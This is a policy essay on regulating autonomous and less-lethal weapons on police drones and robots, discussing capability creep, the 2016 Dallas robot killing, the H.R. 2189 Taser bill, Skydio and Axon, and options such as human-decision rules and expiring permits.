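The objection depends on the setting as well as the device. An electric fence on a border, where people may be fleeing persecution, raises conflicts that a farm fence does not. By the same test, a drone that sprays a gunman firing into a classroom raises few conflicts once someone has correctly identified him. The narrower dignity argument therefore allows for minor harm without ruling out every automatic barrier, but it doesn't clearly exclude the school drone.

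Reducing people to data can also cause a more measurable wrong if a system makes more errors with some groups than with others. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial AI systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two. Recognising a threat is a different task, and newer systems may do better. But a weapon with a similar gap would mistakenly shock people in one group far more often than people in another, and the low number of deaths would be a poor defence.

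### People or objects?

A third position bases the rule on whether the target is a person or an object, rather than how lethal the weapon is. Machines could fire on their own at some objects, such as incoming missiles or hostile drones, but a human would have to decide on any force against a person. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes this distinction for war, and Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to apply it to policing too.

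The ICRC reasons that a target's legal status should stay the same from when someone activates the weapon until it strikes. A warship remains a military target all night, but a soldier's status can change within seconds. Software may confuse a man laying down his rifle with one preparing to fire it. Soldiers may attack a civilian who steals weapons from a base only if he is helping the enemy, but a sensor might record the same movements from an ordinary thief.

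This reasoning applies at least as well to police work. Whether an officer may shock someone depends on what that person is doing at that moment, so police may no longer be allowed to shock a suspect who has dropped a knife. The status of a drone flying over a prison wall changes much less. This difference explains better than lethality does why an autonomous jammer seems acceptable and an autonomous Taser doesn't, though neither is meant to kill.

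Systems that target objects can still hurt people in or under those objects. A machine that disables a speeding car's engine may injure the driver, and a net that catches a drone may drop it on a crowd. These systems therefore still need limits on where and when they operate.

The line also needs a definition of force. A school drone's siren and strobe light are aimed at a person, and if they count as force, a human would have to approve their use. If they don't, legislators must decide how loud or bright a device can be before it becomes a weapon. The rule would then still depend on severity, but at a much lower level than death. A sensible threshold might be whether the device is designed to cause pain or to incapacitate or restrain someone, or whether it could injure them in ordinary use.

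The main drawback of a strict rule against autonomous weapons targeting people is that it would forbid their use even where the case for it is strongest. If an autonomous drone could stop a gunman at a school two seconds sooner than a human pilot, the school would still have to wait for the pilot. Supporters of the rule could accept that loss because they doubt that officials would keep an exception narrow, or they could permit a few emergency uses. They can also take lethality into account. Whether the target is a person or an object can determine whether a human must make the decision, while the severity of the weapon affects when that human may approve its use.

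### Three exemptions, three answers

None of the five premises supports the broadest exemption, which takes less-lethal machines out of a rule altogether. Testing happens before an emergency and record-keeping after it, so neither delays the response. Under the UN's police principles, governments should carefully evaluate "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to protect bystanders. Heyns (2017) described autonomous weapons as platforms that people can fit with lethal or less-lethal arms, so the targeting software needs testing in either case. A legislature could reasonably ask for shorter reports on pepper gel than on rifles, but it could not reasonably waive the reports altogether.

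An exemption from senior review is easier to defend because other officials can still examine the weapon. The Pentagon's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is reasonable, provided that engineers still test the effects on people nearby. There is also a good case for exempting a remote-controlled Taser drone, since a human decides on each shot. Exempting an autonomous weapon aimed at people would remove the review that could establish whether it meets the limits on which the severity argument depends. An independent panel of the kind Heyns proposed could replace the senior officials and might understand the weapon better. Urgency is a weak reason for skipping both reviews, because a school or prison normally chooses its weapons months before it needs them.

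An exemption is hardest to defend when it removes the human decision. At protests, at borders and in most prison disturbances, a person usually has time to judge, and the arguments from necessity and ill-treatment apply even when nobody is likely to die. An active shooting is different enough that a narrow exception is worth considering. A person would first have to confirm the attack, and someone would have to be able to stop the machine. It would operate only briefly, in a small area, with a weapon unlikely to cause lasting injury. The school would also need evidence that the software stops attackers sooner than a pilot using the same drone and gel, without spraying more of the wrong people.

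## How could capability creep undermine an exemption, and what rules could resist it?

An exemption for less-lethal machines can widen without a vote, because suppliers and users can change a machine's payload, power, targets and software after officials approve it. Requiring a human decision before a machine uses any force against a person best resists this, since the rule applies whatever the machine carries. If legislators want exceptions, they can limit each one to a particular payload and use, set an expiry date, and require a new review after specified changes.

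Capability creep is growth in what a machine can do, while usage creep is growth in how much it is used. Usage creep requires no change to the machine, but a department that flies a drone every day has more reasons to ask for an upgrade.

### Five ways an exemption can widen

The simplest change is to put a new payload on the same machine. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, or ATF (2026), has long exempted launchers made for tear gas or flares from the federal rules on "destructive devices". An owner who also keeps anti-personnel ammunition for the launcher loses that exemption, even if they never fire it. A law on armed robots that applied only to what the machine carried when it was approved would not cover a later change of payload.

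Power or dose can grow too. Suppose a prison gets approval for a wall dispenser that releases 5 grams of CS into a closed room of 50 cubic metres. This produces a concentration of 100 milligrams per cubic metre, below the ten-minute limit of 140 in the American emergency guidelines. Prisoners then learn to cover their faces with wet cloth, so the warden switches to 10-gram cartridges, which doubles the concentration to 200, above the limit. Because the dispenser and the chemical haven't changed, the warden may see no reason to ask for approval again.

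A software change may be enough to let a system fire at new targets. The prison might also have an automatic launcher that fires nets at drones carrying drugs over the wall. If a prisoner climbed the fence, the warden might ask the supplier to add climbers to the list of targets. The net itself is fairly harmless, but someone tangled in it four metres up could fall and break their neck.

Software updates can also remove the operator, sometimes gradually. For example, a Taser on a corridor ceiling might at first fire only when a guard presses a button. Guards miss some of the alerts, so an update makes the weapon fire by itself if nobody responds within ten seconds. After one prisoner stabs another during that delay, a second update cuts it to two seconds. The first update made the weapon autonomous, because it let the weapon fire at people when the guard does nothing. Yet even after the second,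 the warden can truthfully say that a guard supervises it.

Finally, a ruling on one product can change what a legal definition covers. In June 2026, ATF ruled that the BolaWrap 150, a hand-held device police use to fire a Kevlar tether around someone's legs, arms or torso, is not a "weapon" under federal firearms law. ATF considered it an instrument of restraint rather than combat, which is a reasonable reading of a law about guns. But if a state barred robots from using "weapons" autonomously and used the federal definition, the rule would not cover a drone that automatically wrapped people's legs, even though someone it caught at the top of a staircase could be hurt as badly as someone who fell after a Taser shock.

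### Dallas, 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest against police violence. Officers cornered him in a college building, where they exchanged fire and negotiated with him for hours. He said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, asked his team for a way to end the standoff without sending anyone into Johnson's line of fire. They put about a pound of C-4 explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, which killed him.

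News reports widely described it as the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Brown later said that his officers had worked out the plan in 15 or 20 minutes and that he would do it again. A grand jury declined to charge them in 2018.

The robot was meant to keep officers away from bombs, and nobody had reviewed it as a weapon. The police could use it as one because it could carry an object to a precise spot while its operator stayed safe. Most armed robots need those same abilities, whatever they carry. No approval process for less-lethal payloads would have caught the change, because the police improvised it during an emergency with equipment they already had.

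In Dallas, people identified Johnson, decided to kill him, drove the robot and detonated the charge, so the case is not an example of growing autonomy. A rule that only required human control would have permitted all of it. Police also had a strong case for using lethal force, since Johnson had killed five people and was threatening to kill more. Critics could still ask whether police might have waited longer or tried gas, but those questions concern necessity and would also arise if a sniper had shot him.

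Dallas police's improvised use of a lethal robot in a 2016 emergency became an argument for a standing power, as a precedent for the lethal-robot policy that San Francisco's supervisors approved in 2022 and then reversed. North Dakota wrote a similar power into its 2025 law, with limits that Dallas police did not have.

### The Taser 10 and H.R. 2189

ATF has classified Tasers more by what propels their probes than by what the probes do to people. The original model used an explosive charge, so ATF (1976) classified it as a firearm. The Air Taser used compressed gas, and ATF confirmed in a 1994 letter to its maker that it was not a firearm. Axon's Taser 10 uses gunpowder, and ATF classified it as a handgun, according to the Michigan police union POAM's *What the H.R. 2189 De-Escalation Act Means for Officers and Agencies* (2026). Axon therefore needs a federal firearms licence to manufacture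 it.

Congress has been considering whether to reverse that classification. The House bill, the *Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act* (H.R. 2189), would create a category called "less-than-lethal projectile device" and exclude it from the federal definition of a firearm. Qualifying devices would also be exempt from the firearms excise tax, which is 10% for pistols and revolvers and 11% for other guns. Senator Bill Hagerty's office (2025) called the Senate version a "technical fix" in *Hagerty, Gallego Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation Supporting Increased Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*.

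Scott Fitzgerald, the Wisconsin Republican who led the case for the bill, said that correctional officers in at least 12 states can't carry firearms on duty and that many states restrict firearms in schools and hospitals (Congressional Record, 2026). He also argued that an officer who fires a Taser could face liability for using deadly force, because some states define deadly force partly as firing a gun.

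Opponents replied that police in all 50 states already use Tasers and that many federal gun rules exempt police purchases. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, said supporters had failed for years to produce one case in which the liability problem arose. Reclassification would also remove, for all buyers, the background check, the serial number and the requirement that metal detectors can find the device. Democrats proposed an amendment limiting the change to police officers acting in their official capacity, which would have met the bill's stated purpose, but Republicans rejected it.

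Supporters of H.R. 2189 are right that the propellant is a poor measure of danger, since a Taser probe delivers its current the same way whether gas or gunpowder launched it. But the tests the bill would use instead are also weak measures of harm.

The first is speed. A device would not qualify if it was designed to fire any projectile faster than 500 feet per second (about 152 metres per second), or could readily be converted to do so. The bill doesn't limit the projectile's weight or width, so the speed limit alone doesn't control how hard it hits.

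| Projectile at 500 feet per second | Energy |
|---|---|
| 3 grams | 35 joules |
| 10 grams | 116 joules |
| 40 grams | 465 joules |

A projectile weighing just over 10 grams could reach the US Army's 120-joule threshold for severe damage without exceeding the speed limit. The 3-gram projectile could also be dangerous. A steel ball of that weight is only about 9 millimetres wide, so it would deliver roughly 0.55 joules per square millimetre, more than twice as much as the Army's rubber ball at 120 joules. A speed limit also doesn't restrict a Taser's electrical charge or how long the shock lasts.

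The bill would also have the Treasury keep a second list, for devices that exceed the limit of 500 feet per second but otherwise qualify. Those devices would still be firearms under the main gun law, but they would be exempt from the firearms tax and from the National Firearms Act, which puts extra controls on especially dangerous or easily concealed weapons. Fitzgerald told the House that the devices covered by the bill do not have "high-velocity projectiles", but that is true only of the main category.

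The conversion test excludes a device that someone could readily convert to fire ordinary ammunition. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, predicted that people would post designs for 3D-printed conversion parts within weeks. Fitzgerald answered that ATF would have to deny the new status to anything easy to modify. Both could be right, because ATF would judge the device it received, and the conversion part might appear a year later. The bill gives the attorney general 90 days to classify a device on request but doesn't require anyone to re-examine it later.

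A letter from opponents, also in the Congressional Record, warned that nothing would prohibit a convicted felon from turning one of these devices into a lethal weapon. This seems overstated, because a device that could fire ordinary ammunition would no longer meet the definition. It would presumably be a firearm again, and the felon could not legally have it. The letter's concern about tracing is stronger, because police might find the converted weapon with no serial number and no record of its sale.

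The last test is whether the device is "designed and intended" for use in a manner unlikely to cause death or serious injury. A Taser could easily pass. But the test doesn't require the manufacturer to measure how often the device injures people, and it assumes that someone uses the weapon as intended. Software that aimed a Taser at the chest, against Axon's advice, would use the same device in an unintended manner.

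The House passed H.R. 2189 on February 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, where Hagerty's version had been pending since April 2025. ATF's classifications remain in effect until a bill becomes law, as POAM told its members. Like the drone bills, H.R. 2189 will lapse in early January 2027 if the Senate doesn't pass it.

The bill doesn't mention drones, robots or autonomy, so its effect on autonomous machines would be indirect. If a city had banned robots from carrying "firearms", as federal law defines them, the ban would cover a robot with a Taser 10 today. It would stop covering that robot when the bill took effect, without any vote by the city council. Police would still need the aviation regulator's permission to fly a drone with a Taser 10 if the Taser counts as a "dangerous weapon".

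### Skydio and Axon

Skydio supplies drones to many American police departments. In its *Engagement and Responsible Use Principles* of July 2020, the company promised "We will not put weapons on our drones" and said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. The statement was still on its website in late November 2026.

By then the company had abandoned the first promise, at least for the military. In June 2025, soldiers at a training area in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed release mechanism, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). A year later, a podcast host asked Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, whether the company had any red lines. Bry said he had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to believe that Skydio would keep the military from arming its drones, according to the interview transcript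 in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. Some employees had wanted to stop the Army's grenade experiments, but he thought it was not the company's place to decide.

Bry gave two reasons. One is that soldiers answer to elected leaders and risk their own lives, so they are better placed than engineers to choose their tools. The other is "adverse selection". The US military will generally obey a company's terms of use, perhaps by not buying the product, while terrorists and hostile states will ignore those terms, so a ban would disarm only the responsible users.

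The second reason has some force in war, but in domestic policing it supports the opposite conclusion. A city's police department is a customer with lawyers, a budget and a contract, so if the city worries that its police will arm a drone, contract terms would probably be obeyed. DroneXL also points out that Bry's position is convenient for a defence contractor, though that doesn't make it wrong. His first reason is an argument for legislation, because it leaves the decision to elected officials, and only a minority of American states have given police any rules on arming drones.

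For police, Bry pointed to city councils, which he said have to approve all of Skydio's police contracts. But approving the original purchase does little to guard against later changes. A council may approve drones for finding missing people and sending video to officers, then hear nothing when the department adds a payload. In California, the department would have to ask the council again if its approved policy didn't allow weapons.

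Police can also end up using drones for more than the purposes that justified buying them. Bry described the drones as narrow tools that respond to known emergencies, like a "flying body camera". Haye Kesteloo, who wrote the DroneXL article, watched New York police keep Skydio drones hovering over the "No Kings" protests, landing them only to change batteries. Those drones carried cameras, not weapons. But if police could legally add a less-lethal payload, they could put it on drones they already fly over crowds.

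Under the $1.2 billion deal announced in November 2026, Axon will be the only seller of Skydio's drones to US and Canadian police. *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) reported that the companies had considered a full takeover. They settled on a minority stake without voting rights, and Skydio keeps control of its defence business. SecurityInfoWatch reported that the transactions should close in late 2026 and early 2027.

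Axon's stake in Skydio carries no vote, so Axon can't use it to order an armed drone, and there are good reasons to buy unarmed ones. Axon says agencies using the Skydio system have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65% (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). But a police department that wanted a Taser drone could now ask the same salesperson about both the Taser and the drone.

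The word "lethal" in Skydio's second promise matters more than it may have seemed to in 2020. The company says that its development process aims at full automation but that "lethal weapons should not be fully automated". Bry did not disown this promise, but it wouldn't rule out a drone that chose when to fire a Taser, because it covers only lethal weapons. The principles of Axon, which sells Tasers, do rule it out. Those voluntary principles are therefore the clearest corporate barrier to an autonomous Taser on a Skydio drone.

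### Does creep have a mechanism?

Critics could fairly call this a slippery-slope argument. A path from pepper gel to autonomous rifles is easy to imagine, but that doesn't make it likely, and none of these cases shows an exempt less-lethal machine turning into an autonomous lethal one. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain what would cause an exemption to widen.

Low cost is one cause of capability creep. Once a department owns the robot, radio link and camera and has trained an operator, it can add or change a weapon cheaply. Dallas police needed only explosives and a short time to plan to arm their robot. Bry would like an autonomous drone to arrive within 15 or 20 seconds of every 911 call, and he says there are about 300 million calls a year. A fleet that size would make sense to its buyers even without weapons, but owning it would make weapons much cheaper to add.

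The people who want a rule loosened also usually have more reason to act than those who want it kept. A manufacturer can gain a market from a new definition, and police may gain a tool. The people the weapon might hit by mistake don't know yet that they are at risk. Frost alleged that Axon had largely written H.R. 2189, though he gave no evidence in the debate. Whether or not that is true, the bill benefits manufacturers, because it lets them request a classification but gives nobody a way to demand that ATF reconsider it.

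Small changes are also hard to police. One warden might cut the guard's response time from ten seconds to eight, and the next might cut it to six. Because each cut is small, both may escape review under a rule that covers only "substantial" changes.

How much these five routes matter depends on how often they widen an exemption. If each has a 4% chance of doing so in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that the exemption is intact after ten years is 0.96^50, or about 13%. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the chance of staying intact is about 78%. Nobody has measured the real rates, so a critic could reasonably expect most exemptions to stay narrow.

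Some limits have lasted. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 and have not reopened the question. The ban on tear gas as a method of warfare has survived since the 1990s, even though some soldiers would find the gas useful. Illinois still bans weapons on police drones. Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* describes a pledge by six companies not to weaponise their robots, and the pledge was still on the company's website in July 2026. The company's terms of sale also forbid customers from using its robots as weapons or using them to harm or intimidate anyone.

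The people restricted by the treaties and the Illinois law can't change them alone, whereas Skydio could change its own promise. Boston Dynamics could also rewrite its terms at any time, so its record is encouraging but less secure. Weapons don't always become more powerful, either. Axon's newer Tasers deliver a smaller charge than the X26. The slippery-slope argument is therefore a good reason to choose rules that are hard to loosen quietly, but not to assume that every exemption will end in disaster.

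### Four kinds of rule

Legislators could ban weapons on drones and robots, limit how much injury the weapons cause, require a human decision whenever the target is a person, or issue narrow permits that expire. The table shows how each option would apply to four machines: a jammer that automatically cuts the radio links of drones near a prison, a piloted school drone with pepper gel, a ceiling-mounted Taser that shocks prisoners who cross a line, and a border tower that releases tear gas when it detects people near a fence. The permit row is based on the assumption that officials waive the human decision only if waiting for it would probably lead to deaths.

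| Rule | Drone jammer | Piloted school drone | Autonomous prison Taser | Border tear-gas sentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on armed machines | Allowed, if "weapon" means something that harms people | Banned | Banned, if the rule covers fixed mounts | Banned, if the rule covers fixed mounts |
| Limit on measured injury | Allowed | Gel probably allowed, ramming probably not | Possibly allowed | Possibly allowed outdoors |
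| Human decision for force against people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if a guard approves each shock | Allowed only if an officer approves each release |
| Narrow, expiring permits | Allowed for jamming drones | Possibly allowed for shootings | Refused, except perhaps in a rare emergency | Refused |

A ban is the simplest rule to enforce. An inspector only has to see whether the machine has a weapon on it, and a stronger dose or a software update makes no difference. The Massachusetts bill H.5444 comes close to a ban, with exceptions such as bomb disposal. But a ban also prohibits uses in which a person has full control, including the barricade robots that Newsom wanted to keep. It could also miss the prison Taser and the border sentry, because a weapon on a ceiling or a tower may not count as a drone or a robot. And police would still own bomb-disposal robots, so a ban would have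 made the Dallas killing illegal but not physically difficult.

A limit on measured injury would correct the main fault in H.R. 2189, because it would depend on what happens to people and not on what the manufacturer intended. It should also exclude weapons that a heavier projectile or a larger dose has made too harmful, if officials test again after the change. But to show with 95% confidence that a weapon seriously injures fewer than 1 person in 1,000, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 uses without a serious injury. The count would have to start again after any software update that could change whom the machine shoots or where it aims.

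An injury limit also leaves the main question about autonomy unanswered. If legislators set the limit at 1 serious injury in 300 uses, the Taser would seem to pass, with a record of about 1 in 400, though the range of uncertainty runs up to 1 in 140, so it might fail. The ceiling-mounted Taser could then shock prisoners without anyone deciding that they posed a threat. In open air, the border sentry might pass by an even wider margin while gassing families who had come to ask for asylum.

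Requiring a human decision deals with both machines. The prison could keep its ceiling Taser if a guard approved each shock, and the jammer could keep working automatically because it targets equipment. Replacing pepper gel with a Taser would not change the requirement, and a new legal definition of "firearm" or "less-lethal" would not change it either, as long as the rule covered any force against a person, including restraint.

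The drafting has to be precise, or a software update can leave the human with nothing to do. A useful definition would require an operator to deliberately release force at a particular person after seeing a current picture. If the operator did nothing, the machine would have to hold fire, so the ten-second default in the corridor would be forbidden. The rule should also cover force that is likely to reach people, because otherwise the border sentry's maker could argue that the sentry targets a zone and not the people in it. An officer approving gas for an area would then have to consider everyone there.

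As Dallas shows, a person can still approve too much force under this rule. The rule also can't ensure that the guard looks carefully. Legislators would therefore still need to limit payloads, when police may use them, and how many machines one operator controls.

Permits could fill that gap, and they could also allow occasional exceptions to the requirement for a human decision. A permit for the school drone might allow only pepper gel, used by trained pilots in one building once a shooting is confirmed. The supplier could build some of these limits into the machine. It could shape the payload connector so that only the approved cartridge fits, and have the drone check an electronic signature on the cartridge before releasing anything. It could also keep the weapon from firing unless its software exactly matches the version that officials tested.

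An officer could tape a pound of explosives to the drone without using the connector, and an engineer with the right keys could sign new software. But these locks make secret changes harder and leave evidence of them. For the same reason, the permit could follow ATF's treatment of gas launchers and lapse once the department acquires a lethal payload made for the drone, even if no one has mounted it.

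The permit should list the changes that require a new review: payload, power or dose, targets, places of use, and anything that alters what the operator has to do. The Pentagon's rule on re-review, by contrast, doesn't name the payload. A specific list also solves the problem of small steps, because the warden would have to report a cut from ten seconds to eight even if nobody considered it substantial.

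Under H.R. 2189, a device would keep its status until someone managed to take it away, whereas a two-year permit would end unless the department applied again and showed what had happened since the last approval. Renewal can become a formality, but that is less likely if the department has to publish its results first. Those reports would need to include every release of force, the payload and software version, the time the operator had to decide, any injuries, and the false alerts that someone caught before the machine fired. If a school had no real emergencies in two years, which is likely, the report on its drone could instead describe surprise drills with unarmed students and plain-clothes officers.

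A small school district or sheriff's office may not be able to afford all this. Officials could lighten the burden for the jammer by making its permit a standard form, as long as the form covered falling drones and interference with emergency radios. They have less reason to do so for weapons aimed at people. A department that can't afford to record when its machine hurts someone can still use an unarmed drone to show officers the danger before they arrive.
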